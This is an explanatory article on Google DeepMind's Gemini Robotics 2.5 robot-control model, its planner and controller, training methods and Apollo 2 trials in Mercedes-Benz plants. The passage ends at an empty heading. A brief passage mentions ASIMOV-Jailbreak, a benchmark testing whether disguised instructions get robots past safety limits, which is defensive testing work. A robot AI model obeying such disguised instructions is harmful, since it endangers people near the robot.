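# Gemini Robotics 2.5 and its tests in Mercedes-Benz factories

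## What Google DeepMind released, and the robots it runs on

Gemini Robotics 2.5 is an AI model that controls robots. It takes in pictures from a robot's cameras and an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs the movements that carry out the instruction. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released it on 10 November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) presented it as DeepMind's most capable model of its kind, with gains in dexterity, reliability and safety. DeepMind also reported on a trial with the carmaker Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik, a Texan company that builds humanoid robots. Apptronik's Apollo 2 robots sorted metal brackets in two working car plants, at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany.

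The public cannot use Gemini Robotics 2.5. DeepMind has opened it to Google's robotics partners, as the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). DeepMind released the previous version on similar terms in July. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) offered it to "early-access partners", and the product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, has a waitlist for anyone else who wants to test it. Developers can use a companion model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, through Google AI Studio, the company's web service for building on its models. ER 2 plans a robot's work but does not move its joints, so outside researchers can test the planning themselves but depend on DeepMind and its partners for evidence about the movement.

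### Stored motions and learned control

A conventional factory robot is an arm that repeats stored motions. To set one up, a technician uses a hand-held control box to move the arm through a series of positions, saving the angles of its joints at each one. The technician then sets how fast the arm moves between positions, when the gripper opens and closes, and which signals the arm must wait for, such as one from a conveyor when a part arrives. The robot's computer then repeats the sequence, often to within a fraction of a millimetre.

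This works because engineers arrange everything else around the arm. A jig holds each part in the same spot, and a fence usually keeps people out. If a part is a few centimetres out of place, the gripper misses it. Cameras allow some variation, since software can find the part in an image and shift the stored motion to match, but an engineer still has to specify what the software should find and what the arm should do in each case. Loose brackets in a bin create a great many cases because they lie at every angle and on top of one another. A change of product can mean redoing much of this work.

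A vision-language-action model uses a neural network instead of stored positions. A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following hand-written rules. It takes the latest camera images and the instruction, and computes what the arms and hands should do next. After the robot moves a little, the cameras take new pictures and the network computes the next movement. Because each movement depends on the current images, the robot needs no special rule for a bracket that has slid to one side.

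The drawback is that these models are less predictable than conventional programs. An engineer can't read a large neural network and work out where the arm will go, as they could with a conventional program. The only practical way to find out how well the model does a job is to let it try many times and count the successes, so much of the evidence about these models consists of success rates.

The examples are mostly demonstrations, which are recordings of a task done correctly that pair each camera image with the movement that followed it. People often make them by teleoperation, driving the robot remotely while a computer records. Training then adjusts the network until, given the same images, it produces movements close to the person's. Gemini Robotics gets its grasp of language from Gemini, Google's general AI model. It began as a version of Gemini, according to Bloomberg's *Google unveils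 Gemini AI for robots struggling with dexterity* (2026). Gemini has already learned from large amounts of text and images what words such as "green" and "shelf" refer to, so nobody has to define them for the robot.

Clearing up a room takes many actions in a sensible order, and some of them will fail the first time. DeepMind uses an embodied reasoning model, the "ER" in its product names, as the planner. It breaks a job into steps, sends each step to a vision-language-action model and checks the outcome. Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a vision-language-action model, which acts as the controller and turns each step into movement.

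The end effector is whatever sits at the end of a robot's arm, usually a gripper or a hand. A degree of freedom is one independent way of moving. A door on its hinges has one, while a loose object in space has six, three for position and three for orientation, so an arm generally needs at least six joints to bring a tool to any point within reach at any angle. A simple two-fingered gripper adds one more, because it only opens and closes. The five-fingered SharpaWave hand that DeepMind has used on Apollo 2 has 22. Such a hand can do far more than a gripper, but it is much harder to control because the controller has to get every degree of freedom right from moment to moment.

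### The models before 2.5

In March 2025, DeepMind introduced the original Gemini Robotics, which turns images and language into robot actions. In June 2025, it introduced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a version small enough to run on the robot's own computer, which matters where a network connection is slow or missing.

Gemini Robotics 1.5 followed on 25 September 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) described it as able to learn across embodiments, meaning that what a model learns on one robot body speeds up learning on another. Without this transfer, each new robot would need its own full set of demonstrations, which are slow to collect. ER 1.5, the planner released alongside it, could make detailed multi-step plans and use digital tools. DeepMind opened ER 1.5 to developers on the day of release and gave the controller to selected partners, a division it has kept since.

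In 2026, ER 1.6, an update to the planner alone, added the ability to read instruments such as pressure gauges and sight glasses, the small windows that show the liquid level in a tank or pipe. Google says the idea came from work with the robot maker Boston Dynamics.

The largest change came on 30 July 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2. Earlier controllers mainly moved a humanoid's upper body, which limited it to work at a table. Version 2 could control the whole body, so a robot could walk to an object, crouch and pick it up. DeepMind released a new planner, ER 2, and a new on-device model at the same time. ER 2 also let different types of robot share a job. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a demonstration in which Apollo 2 works with a two-armed robot made by Franka.

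Gemini Robotics 2.5 arrived a little over three months later. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, advertises control of a whole humanoid "from feet to fingertips" and of hands with 22 degrees of freedom, both of which version 2 already had. For the new version, DeepMind mainly reports that the robots succeed more often and work faster, on tasks that require finer handling.

### Apptronik and Apollo 2

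The robot in the Mercedes-Benz trial has a longer history than the model that controls it. In 2011 Nick Paine, then a doctoral student at the University of Texas, and his adviser Luis Sentis joined a NASA team that was building Valkyrie, a humanoid robot, for a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Valkyrie did not win, but Paine and Sentis kept working with it. In 2016 they founded Apptronik in Austin with Jeff Cardenas, now its chief executive. The company's first job was a NASA contract to develop a liquid-cooled actuator, the part of a robot that turns a command into movement, according to NASA's *Humanoid Robots Assist Assembly Lines* (2026).

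Apptronik began working with Mercedes-Benz in March 2024 and announced its partnership with DeepMind nine months later. Google and Mercedes-Benz were also among the main investors when Apptronik raised more than $400 million in 2025, and Apptronik's *Press Releases* name both as repeat investors in the funding round it closed in February 2026 at over $935 million. All three companies behind the factory trial therefore have a stake in its success.

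The Apollo 2 robot's upper body can be mounted on two legs or on a wheeled base. Apptronik's *Apollo 2* recommends legs for spaces built for people and wheels where stability and a high volume of work matter more. The wheeled version also fits existing safety standards for industrial mobile robots, which makes it easier to bring into a working plant.

Few measurements of Apollo 2 have been published. Humanoid.Guide, an online catalogue of robots, lists it as 173 cm tall and 75 kg, with a top speed of 5 km/h and a load of 25 kg, but marks the entry "Not Verified". The battery lasts four hours, and workers can swap it for a charged one. The catalogue gives the price as $85,000 and the robot's status as "prototype". These figures are close to those The Robot Report gave for the first Apollo, which was 172 cm tall, weighed 72.5 kg, lifted 25 kg and had a battery that Apptronik expected to last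 four hours. Either the body changed little between versions or the catalogue reused some of the old numbers.

Humanoid.Guide lists Apollo 2 with 35 degrees of freedom, 12 of them in the hands. A single SharpaWave hand, the type used in DeepMind's demonstrations of knot-tying and bag-sealing, has 22, so the entry must describe a version with simpler hands. Apollo 2 therefore has more than one configuration, and results from one may not apply to another.

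Even less is public about the sensors. The catalogue doesn't list the camera resolution, the onboard processor, or the delay between a camera image and the robot's responding movement, which limits how quickly the robot can correct a slipping grip. It does describe how Apollo 2 communicates with people. The robot can speak, and it has lights, an LED mouth, and a chest display that shows the battery level and task progress.

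### Robot Park

Apptronik unveiled Apollo 2 on 30 June 2026, after using it for more than a year, mainly to produce training data. That work is centred at Robot Park, a site of nearly 90,000 square feet (about 8,400 square metres) in Austin. Apptronik opened the newly expanded site on the day it unveiled Apollo 2. Sriram, reporting for Reuters, wrote that Apptronik had developed the site with DeepMind.

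Inside, fleets of Apollo 2 robots on legs and on wheels practise tasks from logistics, manufacturing and retail. People teleoperate the robots in some sessions and let them work on their own in others. The recordings are used to train the Gemini Robotics models, and the improved models are then loaded onto the robots. Apptronik also uses physics simulations to speed up hardware and software design, according to its *Welcome to Robot Park* (2026). Cardenas has described the site as a factory for data, according to eWeek's *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’* (2026), which cites Reuters. Apptronik speaks of "significant quantities" of data but gave no count of hours or demonstrations when it announced the opening.

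Apptronik has also set up similar data collection outside Austin, at DeepMind, the logistics company GXO and Mercedes-Benz. Mercedes-Benz was thus supplying training data for Gemini Robotics months before DeepMind reported the results from the carmaker's plants. Neither Apptronik nor DeepMind has said whether any of that data came from the production lines in the trial.

eWeek pointed out a commercial risk for Apptronik, which is that competitors may end up with the intelligence its robots helped to train. DeepMind is open about wanting a model for every kind of robot, and when it released version 2 it thanked Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots as partners alongside Apptronik. Apptronik plans to profit from a later robot, Apollo 3, which is to be the commercial product and to incorporate the lessons of Apollo 2 from the start. The robots that worked in the Mercedes-Benz plants belong to the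 generation that Apptronik built for learning.

### What DeepMind reported on 10 November

The main claims in the release were these:

- Gemini Robotics 2.5 can control many types of robot, from tabletop arms to complete humanoids.
- DeepMind evaluated it on more than 200 real-world tasks, which 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, describes as combining advanced tools, objects that change shape and fragile items. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.
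- Apollo 2 robots in the Mercedes-Benz plants achieved a 96% success rate at kitting, which means picking parts from bulk containers and placing them in the order the assembly line needs.
- A new open-source benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, tests whether disguised instructions can get a robot past its safety limits. The 99.5% resistance that DeepMind reported on it belongs to Gemini 4 Argon, a separate Google model, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) also notes.

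## How planning and movement are divided between two models

DeepMind uses a planner to decide the order of the steps in a task and a controller, Gemini Robotics 2.5, to manage the robot's grip. These decisions happen at very different speeds. When a robot changes a light bulb, the order stays the same for the whole job, because the old bulb has to come out before the new one goes in, but the grip on the glass may need correcting several times a second.

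DeepMind explained the arrangement in detail in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), its technical report on an earlier version. Google described the same basic design for ER 2.

### One job, step by step

If someone asks a robot to put a new bulb in a lamp, the planner, ER 2, receives the request along with live video from the robot's cameras. It can take in video, sound and text over a connection that stays open in both directions, so it can send a command while new images are still arriving.

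The planner has to find the objects that matter to the job. It is a version of Gemini with extra training on problems about physical space, so it can recognise a lamp and mark its position in the image. In *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, Byrne and Xia (2025) showed an earlier planner a kitchen and asked it to point to the dish soap, the tap, a rice cooker and a unicorn, but only to objects that were there. That condition kept the model from inventing a position for the unicorn. Other software can combine such a point with readings from a depth sensor to locate the object in space.

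The planner then breaks the job into steps. For the lamp, it might tell the robot to unscrew the old bulb, put it down, pick up the new one and screw it in until it is tight. Some jobs need information that the cameras can't supply. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives the example of packing a suitcase for London. With the user's permission, the planner looks up the travel itinerary and the weather forecast before it chooses any clothes. It then issues instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage".

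To carry out a step, the planner calls the controller as a tool. A tool is a function whose name, purpose and required input a developer has described to the planner. When the planner outputs the name and an input, ordinary software runs the function and returns the result. The controller's input is a plain sentence, such as "unscrew the old bulb". Other tools can include Google Search and navigation software that takes the robot to a given place.

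ER 2 can therefore work with different controllers and robots. Google demonstrated this with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. ER 2 called Spot's own functions for walking and moving its arm, and Spot fetched some popcorn.

Once the planner calls the controller, it outputs movements in action chunks, short sequences that often last a second or two, and reads new camera images before each one. Kadam and Parsa (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that a model that computes a few times a second has to control a robot that needs commands tens of times a second. Each chunk therefore contains enough commands to keep the robot moving until the next one is ready. On a humanoid, a separate balance controller turns the movement targets into joint commands.

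Meanwhile, the planner uses incoming video to estimate how much of the step is done. When the bulb is tight, it sends the next instruction. If the bulb has slipped from the robot's fingers, the planner can add a step to pick it up and then try again. ER 2 can identify the last step the robot completed correctly and continue from there instead of restarting the whole job, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026).

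The planner can also ask a person for help. Parada reported that DeepMind released version 2 with a benchmark that tests whether a planner can predict that a task is impossible and ask for help when it is uncertain. The benchmark also covers some of the planner's safety checks.

It can be hard to judge from video whether a step is finished. A bulb that is one turn short of tight looks almost the same as a tight one. The best visual clue may be that the bulb stops turning while the hand keeps twisting. A person would feel the resistance, but Google lists video, sound and text as the inputs for ER 2, so a developer would have to send it force readings as text. Tying a trash bag is similar, since a loose knot can look firm until someone lifts the bag.

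### Which planner works with version 2.5

DeepMind has probably paired version 2.5 with ER 2, but neither its product page nor 凤凰网's report on its announcement gives the planner's version number. The product page lists 2.5 beside "our embodied reasoning model". 凤凰网 attributes the Mercedes-Benz result to "Gemini Robotics ER" and 2.5 together, with the ER model tracking the overall workflow and 2.5 controlling the arms and hands. ER 2 was a little over three months old at the time.

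The other candidate for the planner in the factories is Gemini 4 Argon, the general Google model that DeepMind compared with ER 2 in its test of disguised instructions. 凤凰网 describes ER 2 as the previous generation's baseline in that comparison, which may mean that DeepMind plans to move planning to Argon or a model based on it. But 凤凰网 does not report that Argon directed any robots in the factories. If the factory robots used a planner other than ER 2, Google's published measurements of ER 2 don't apply to it.

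### Why noticing failures matters

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the planner's checks. If the controller completes each step of a ten-step job 95% of the time, and every step has to succeed at the first attempt, the chance of finishing the job is about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

Now suppose the planner can trigger one retry of each failed step it detects. If it detects every failure, a step fails for good only when both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and all ten succeed about 98% of the time.

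If the planner detects only 80% of failures, fewer steps succeed on a retry. The first attempt still succeeds 95% of the time, and detected failures that succeed on a retry add 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 3.8 percentage points. Each step then succeeds 98.8% of the time, and the whole job about 89% of the time.

| Share of failures noticed | Job succeeds with one retry per step | Job succeeds with unlimited retries |
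|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 77% | 77% |
| 80% | 89% | 90% |
| All | 98% | 100% |

Extra retries barely help when the planner misses failures. If it detects 80% of them, one in every hundred first attempts fails undetected. Over ten steps, that spoils almost one job in ten, however many retries are allowed.

The alternative is a more skilful controller, but to finish 98% of jobs without retries, it could fail only about one step in 400, compared with one in 20 in the example. Perfect detection is unrealistic too, but a planner that notices 80% of failures helps as much as cutting the controller's failure rate from 5% to 1.2%. Detection therefore matters as much as skill in a long job, and a developer may find it easier to improve.

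The calculation assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, which is often too optimistic. A dropped bulb may break, which rules out a retry. If the robot misjudged the socket and put the bulb in at an angle, it may make the same mistake again. In these cases the planner has to change the plan or call a person.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If the planner wrongly classifies a tight bulb as loose, the robot will twist it again, which wastes time and could crack the glass. A planner set to flag anything doubtful will catch more failures but also interrupt more steps that went well. A useful test of failure detection would have to measure both missed failures and false alarms.

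### How well ER 2 tracks progress

Google has published two figures for how well ER 2 follows a task on video. The lower one is 57.4% accuracy on progress classification, a test in which the model assigns each video frame to one of five equal levels of completion, from 0–20% to 80–100%. Google reports that ER 2 did better than earlier versions and competing models. Random guessing among five equally common levels would be right 20% of the time.

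The score counts all mistakes equally. If a task is 39% complete and the model puts it in the 40–60% level, the answer is wrong but would hardly affect the robot's work. An answer of 80–100% would lower the score by the same amount, but it could make the planner move on far too early. A model that scores 57.4% would be much more useful if most of its errors were near misses than if they were large.

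Even perfect progress classification would not distinguish a nearly tight bulb from a fully tight one, because both fall in the top level. It is better suited to detecting stalled steps. If the estimate has not changed after the robot has been twisting for 20 seconds, something has probably gone wrong, and the planner can change its instruction before the step ends.

The planner needs what Google calls moment finding to decide exactly when to switch steps. In this test, the model must pick the video frame in which an important event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee into a cup. ER 2 was 91.3% accurate, and its answers were off by an average of 0.96 seconds, early or late.

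The 0.96-second average could reflect many small errors or a few very large ones. A one-second error would make little difference when a robot puts a bulb on a table, but it could make the robot overfill a cup. The average also doesn't include the model's response time, so a planner could identify the right frame and still react too late if it took several seconds to compute the answer. Google reports that ER 2 runs four times as fast as much larger models with similar accuracy, at a fraction of the computing cost.

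Neither figure is the share of failures that ER 2 detects during a job, which is required for the retry calculation. Google's success detection test is closer, since it measures how well a model can tell whether a task has succeeded or failed. ER 2 had the highest accuracy of the models Google compared. It assesses continuous video, whereas the previous version relied on still images, so it can detect a spill or a slip while the step is still under way. Video would also show that a bulb went into its socket crooked, which a photograph taken at the end might miss.

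ER 1.5 could already describe a sequence of actions in a video. Byrne and Xia gave it a recording of two robot arms tidying pens, and it listed each movement with its start and end times. When they asked it to re-examine seven seconds of the recording, it described what happened second by second. ER 2 applies this kind of understanding to live video, so its answers can affect what the robot does next.

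Google also compared ER 2 with its predecessor, ER 1.6, at using tools to complete tasks. It tested them with a controller moving a real robot, with a controller moving a simulated robot, and with a person driving the robot remotely on the planner's instructions. ER 2 did better in all three tests. A skilled human driver makes few movement errors, so most failures in that test must come from the planning. Researchers can easily repeat a test many times in a simulator, though it may leave out some of the ways real objects slip and bend. Tests on a real robot show how the two models perform together, but either model may have caused a failure.

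These tests measured ER 2 with the controllers available in July. Version 2.5 may fail less often or in different ways, and a planner that detects one controller's typical mistakes may be worse at detecting another's.

### Two models or one

A single network could, in principle, handle both planning and movement. Kadam and Parsa sort current designs into three types. In the simplest, one network turns images and instructions directly into movements. In a dual system, a slow network interprets the scene and passes lists of numbers to a fast network that produces movements, and engineers train the two together. In a hierarchy, a planner sends a separately trained controller something a person can interpret, such as a sentence or a path drawn on the image.

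DeepMind pairs a planner with a controller. The terms for this kind of design are not yet settled. It fits the description of a hierarchy, but SiliconANGLE calls it a "dual-system" architecture.

Memory is a strong reason to separate the models. Kadam and Parsa point out that most controllers use only the current camera images. Such a controller can't tell whether the robot has already turned a light bulb three times or is just starting. Giving it a long video history takes a lot of computing and can teach it false connections between past events and the correct next movement. A separate planner can keep track of the history without slowing the fast loop that moves the hands.

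Separating the two models also protects the planner's general knowledge. Kadam and Parsa report that attaching an untrained movement network to a vision-language model can damage the model's knowledge of what words and images mean. Engineers have found ways to limit the damage, but a planner that doesn't produce movements avoids the problem. ER 1.5 kept all of Gemini's general abilities, according to *Gemini Robotics 1.5*.

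Separating the two models also lets DeepMind update the planner on its own, as it did with ER 1.6, and lets robot makers use the planner with their own controllers. This suits DeepMind's aim of supplying every kind of robot. When a job goes wrong, engineers can read the instructions that passed between the models to tell whether the fault was in the planning or the movement, such as whether the planner chose the wrong bulb or the robot dropped the right one.

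The main argument for a single network is that a planner's sentence leaves out details the controller needs. "Screw in the bulb" does not specify how hard to grip the glass or how the bulb is sitting in the hand. The controller has to work these out from its own images, even if the planner has already detected something useful. A planner may also call for a movement that the controller never learned. Training both functions together would let each adjust to the other. Kadam and Parsa describe one such network, π0.5, which generates the next subtask as text before it outputs the movements, so it keeps a readable plan without a separate planner.

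DeepMind's controller Gemini Robotics 1.5 could generate short notes between movements, which DeepMind calls thinking. In the suitcase example, the planner gives the instruction to put the jacket into the luggage, and the controller divides that into steps of a few seconds each, starting with picking up the jacket. It can divide these further into instructions such as "move the gripper to the left". Because the controller was trained on language as well as movement, it can simplify the task in words and then only has to turn a simple phrase into motion.

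DeepMind tested the effect of thinking by running the same controller with it switched on and off. The tasks had several steps, such as sorting clothes by colour, and DeepMind scored how far the robot got. It alternated the two settings on the same real robot so that changes in lighting or wear would affect both equally. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports a "sizable improvement" with thinking on. Researchers outside DeepMind found a similar improvement with OpenVLA, an openly available model. Training it to reason about plans and object positions before acting raised its success rate by 28 percentage points without any new robot data, according to Kadam and Parsa.

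DeepMind advertises this ability in the new controller too, describing it on the version 2.5 page as a model that "uses reasoning to adapt its behavior" to unexpected tasks. The planner still manages the whole job, but the controller can work out some of the smaller steps itself.

### Where the models run and when they think

A large model needs more computing power than most robots can carry, and the processors drain the battery. Running the model in a data centre avoids both problems and lets the developer update every robot at once. It also adds a delay while images travel to the data centre and commands come back, and if the connection fails, the commands stop arriving.

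The planner can tolerate delay better than the controller. Taking an extra half-second to confirm that a bulb is tight only slows the work slightly, but the robot may drop a slipping bulb if the controller responds half a second late. It therefore makes sense to run the planner remotely and keep fast corrections on the robot.

In the original Gemini Robotics, the controller itself had two parts, a large vision-language network that ran in the cloud and a smaller network on the robot that produced the movements. Kadam and Parsa note that DeepMind did not explain how it connected or trained the two parts. On its product page, DeepMind calls the separate on-device controller a "lightweight version" of the main model, which suggests that the full version 2.5 needs more computing power than a typical robot has on board.

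Thinking also takes time, wherever the model runs. ER 1.5 lets developers set a thinking budget, which limits how much reasoning the model may write before it answers. Byrne and Xia found that a small budget was enough for simple tasks such as detecting an object, while results on harder reasoning tasks improved with a larger one. If the robot waits for the answer, a larger budget means a longer pause between movements.

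ER 2 can plan the next step while the controller is still carrying out the current one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job has ten steps, each with three seconds of planning and ten seconds of movement. A robot that stops to plan before every step takes 130 seconds. A robot that plans while it moves waits only before the first step, so it takes 103 seconds. On a production line, where each repetition has a fixed time, this difference could determine whether the robot can do the job.

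A planner that runs between movements can use the result of the last step. If it works ahead while the robot is still moving, its plan depends on the current step succeeding. If the robot drops the new bulb, for example, the planner has to replace the instruction to screw it in with one to find it. Working ahead saves the most time when steps rarely fail and the planner detects failures quickly.

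### Sharing a job between robots

When ER 2 divides a job between robots, as it did with Apollo 2 and the Franka robot, the robots share information about the task and hand work to each other. Google argues that no single robot suits every task, since a wheeled robot may work well indoors while a humanoid may handle uneven ground better.

Each handover is another action that the planner has to time correctly. If one robot passes a bulb to another, it must keep hold until the other has a firm grip, or the bulb will fall.

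## Training the model and adapting it to a new task

DeepMind has disclosed little about how it trained Gemini Robotics 2.5. Its product page lists the model's abilities but not its training data or method. *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, which covers the September 2025 version, is still the fullest account of how DeepMind makes a controller. For that version, DeepMind started with a Gemini model and trained it on recordings from three kinds of robot. A technique called motion transfer let each robot benefit from the others' recordings. Anyone who needs the controller for a particular job can then post-train it on that job.

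DeepMind probably made version 2.5 in much the same way. Like the earlier models, it works with many types of robot (Dotson, 2026, *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model*). The on-device model released in July also inherited motion transfer from 1.5, according to Parada. But DeepMind may since have changed the amount of data, the size of the network or the method.

### Robot data from several bodies

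Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data, before developers adapt it to a particular use. Gemini learns what a mug looks like during pretraining, but it needs demonstrations to learn how to move a robot's wrist to pick one up.

DeepMind trained version 1.5 on recordings of three robots doing thousands of tasks: ALOHA (a pair of arms at a table), a two-armed Franka robot, and Apptronik's Apollo. It also trained the model on public text, images and video from the internet, which probably helped the model keep its general knowledge while it learned to move.

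Robot recordings are scarce compared with text. *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026) describes DROID, a research collection of about 76,000 demonstrations recorded by people in many places. The demonstrations average about 17 seconds and total only 350 hours. A robot has to perform every example physically, and a failed attempt can damage the robot or the object. Videos of people are far more plentiful but don't include the movement commands. A clip of someone opening a jar shows the lid turning, but not how far each joint of a robot would have to move or how hard its fingers should press.

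### Motion transfer

A recording from one robot can't be replayed unchanged on another. A recording of ALOHA opening a drawer contains movements for ALOHA's joints and grippers. Apollo's arms have different joints and proportions, so the same movements would send its hand to the wrong place. The general pattern of the task is the same for both robots, which have to grip the handle and then pull it straight back.

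Motion transfer is a DeepMind training method that helps the controller learn such patterns across robots. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* introduces it together with a new network design, and describes motion transfer as aligning the different robot bodies and extracting what they have in common.

To measure the effect, DeepMind trained versions of the controller on one robot's data, on data from all three robots, and on all the data with motion transfer. It then tested each robot on tasks recorded only on a different robot. Versions trained on a single robot's data did poorly. With motion transfer, ALOHA and the Franka robot each completed tasks recorded only on the other. Apollo, which is much harder to control, could perform skills recorded only on ALOHA.

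The benefit depended on how much data each robot already had. ALOHA had a lot of data, and adding the other robots' recordings made little difference until DeepMind also applied motion transfer. The Franka robot had a moderate amount and gained from both. Apollo had the least data and gained the most from the extra recordings, but motion transfer helped it less. DeepMind suggests that a humanoid may be too different from a pair of arms for the method to align the two well.

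If that is still true, recordings from two-armed robots can help Apollo 2 but can't replace recordings of Apollo 2 itself. This would explain why Apptronik and DeepMind collect so much humanoid data at Robot Park.

Motion transfer also speeds up moving a controller to a new body. Parada reports that On-Device 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot, even one with a very different shape and different sensors, in a few hours and typically with fewer than 200 examples. DeepMind demonstrated this on robots from Dexmate and Trossen and on the SO101 arm, but its announcement gives no success rates. A humanoid on legs would be a harder test because it also has to keep its balance.

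### Post-training on one task

Version 1.5 could do many tasks without further training, but a production line needs a robot that almost never fails at one task. For post-training, people record demonstrations of that task, ideally with the same parts, containers and lighting as on the production line. Engineers then continue training the model on those recordings.

*Gemini Robotics*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with two DeepMind researchers, describes how post-training made the first version of the model more reliable on specific tasks, in some cases with as few as 100 demonstrations. Preparing the robots for the Mercedes-Benz plants took weeks.

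Specialising a model can make it less flexible. DeepMind post-trained the original Gemini Robotics separately for the Franka robot and for Apollo, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* notes that these models could do little beyond variations of the tasks in their training. That may be acceptable in a plant where the robot handles the same parts every day, but new parts could require new training.

Outside teams can post-train the on-device model without access to its weights, the network's internal values. They submit demonstrations to DeepMind's training service and receive an adapted model. This protects DeepMind's work but prevents teams from using training methods that require changing the network directly.

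### Why copying people is not enough

A model trained only on demonstrations learns what people did in the situations they encountered. Skilled operators rarely drop things, so their recordings show few dropped objects. But the robot will make small errors of its own, and each one changes what its cameras see next.

A robot may grip a bottle slightly too low, causing it to tilt. If no demonstration shows a tilted bottle, the model has no example of how to straighten it, and its next movement is likely to be worse. The bottle then tilts further and the scene looks even less like the training data, a process engineers call drift.

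Drift does the most damage in long tasks. For example, if a task has 50 action chunks and the model has a 1% chance of making an error in each, a model that always recovers immediately will get half a chunk wrong on average. If it never recovers, every chunk after the first error will also be wrong, and the average rises to about 11. Doubling the length of the task raises the average to one chunk with recovery and about 37 without it.

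Humanoids are especially prone to drift. The same action chunk can leave the hand in different places, depending on delays, on how closely the joints follow the balance controller's commands, and on what the hand touches. The robot also shifts its body to stay upright, which moves its cameras.

Additional demonstrations reduce drift only if they include the kinds of mistakes the model will make. An operator can start some recordings with a tilted bottle, but has to guess what those mistakes will be. Letting the robot work and recording its errors as they happen is more reliable. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) did this in *π\*0.6* with a method called RECAP. The robot attempts the task on its own, and an expert takes over remotely when it needs correcting. The corrections show the model how to recover from situations it actually got into. RECAP also uses the robot's unaided attempts,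 and a second network estimates how each action affected the outcome.

### The CLIFT study

In *CLIFT* (July 2026), Chen, Srikanth and colleagues from the University of California, Berkeley, DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA measured how much practice could improve a Gemini controller. They trained Gemini Robotics On-Device, the smaller controller introduced in 2025, rather than Gemini Robotics 2.5. They ran it not on Apollo but on the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, which had two multi-fingered hands and two cameras in its head.

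The robot learned three tasks. In box packing, it grasped an object and placed it in a box. In cup insertion, it steadied a cup carrier with one hand while inserting a bottle with the other. In plate handover, it picked up a plate with one hand, passed it to the other and set it down at a target. The objects were on a table, but the robot had to balance on its legs throughout.

The team recorded two hours of demonstrations for each task. The operator wore a virtual-reality headset and ankle trackers and held a controller in each hand, so the robot could follow the operator's whole-body movements. DeepMind's service then trained the model on the recordings.

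Next, the robot attempted each task 100 times. The team used these attempts to measure the success rate after demonstrations alone, then scored them and added them to the training data. The service trained a new version of the model, which made another 100 attempts at each task, and the team repeated the process. Each training run started from the original On-Device model and used all the data collected so far. After two cycles, the training data for each task included 200 practice attempts but no new demonstrations.

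The team put π0.5, a controller from the American company Physical Intelligence, through the same programme. π0.5 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and modify it.

| Task | On-Device, demonstrations only | On-Device, after two cycles | π0.5, demonstrations only | π0.5, after two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box packing | 93% | 100% | 59% | 76% |
| Cup insertion | 70% | 98% | 50% | 56% |
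| Plate handover | 53% | 96% | 5% | 30% |

On-Device had already improved on all three tasks after the first cycle, though Chen and colleagues mostly show those intermediate rates in a chart. Plate handover improved the most, from 47 failures in 100 to 4.

Some of the improvement came from behaviour that no operator had demonstrated. In box packing, the robot learned to nudge and turn the box into a better position before grasping it. In cup insertion, it learned to try again if the bottle missed.

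### How practice becomes training data

A failed attempt may still contain good movements. The robot might grip the plate well, pass it across smoothly and then drop it. If the whole attempt were labelled a failure, the model would learn to avoid the good grip along with the drop. CLIFT therefore scores attempts moment by moment and labels each action chunk separately.

The scoring began with a human expert, who compared 100 pairs of recordings and chose the better one in each. Besides success at the task, the expert considered whether the grip was clean, the movement smooth and the contact safe.

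The team then asked GPT-5.5, a general model from OpenAI, to score frames from the same recordings from 0 to 100. The team shuffled the frames, so the model had to judge each one by what it showed. Any frame that showed a listed failure scored zero, however well the robot had done before. GPT-5.5 produced 12 sets of scores for each recording, and the team selected the sets that best matched the expert's choices. They used these to train a smaller model, which scored all the practice attempts from then on.

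Some situations are easier than others, so a high score doesn't always mean the robot moved well. Straightening a tilted bottle may earn a lower score than lifting an upright one, even if the robot does it well. To allow for this, the software searched the other attempts for moments when the scene looked similar. It then added up the scores over the next 1.8 seconds in each case, giving later moments less weight.

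Suppose it found 20 other attempts in which the bottle had tilted similarly. If the robot did better than at least 14 of them over the next 1.8 seconds, its action chunk ranked in the top 30% and received a positive label. Otherwise, the label was negative. A good recovery could therefore receive a positive label even if the robot later failed the task.

Each training example combined the camera images, the instruction, the action chunk and its label. All human demonstrations counted as positive. The model trained on both kinds of example and learned to associate the labels with better and worse movements. When the robot was working, the team always gave the model the positive label along with the instruction, which steered it towards better movements.

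Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler method that kept only the best 30% of attempts. It worked about as well as the full method for box packing and cup insertion, but reached only about 84% on plate handover, compared with 96% for the full method. The robot had failed almost half of its first plate handovers, so discarding the poor attempts also discarded many useful movements.

The team judged success separately from the scoring model, using a fixed criterion for each task. The scoring model could have rewarded movements that looked good without completing the task, but this would not have raised the reported success rates.

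### How far the results go

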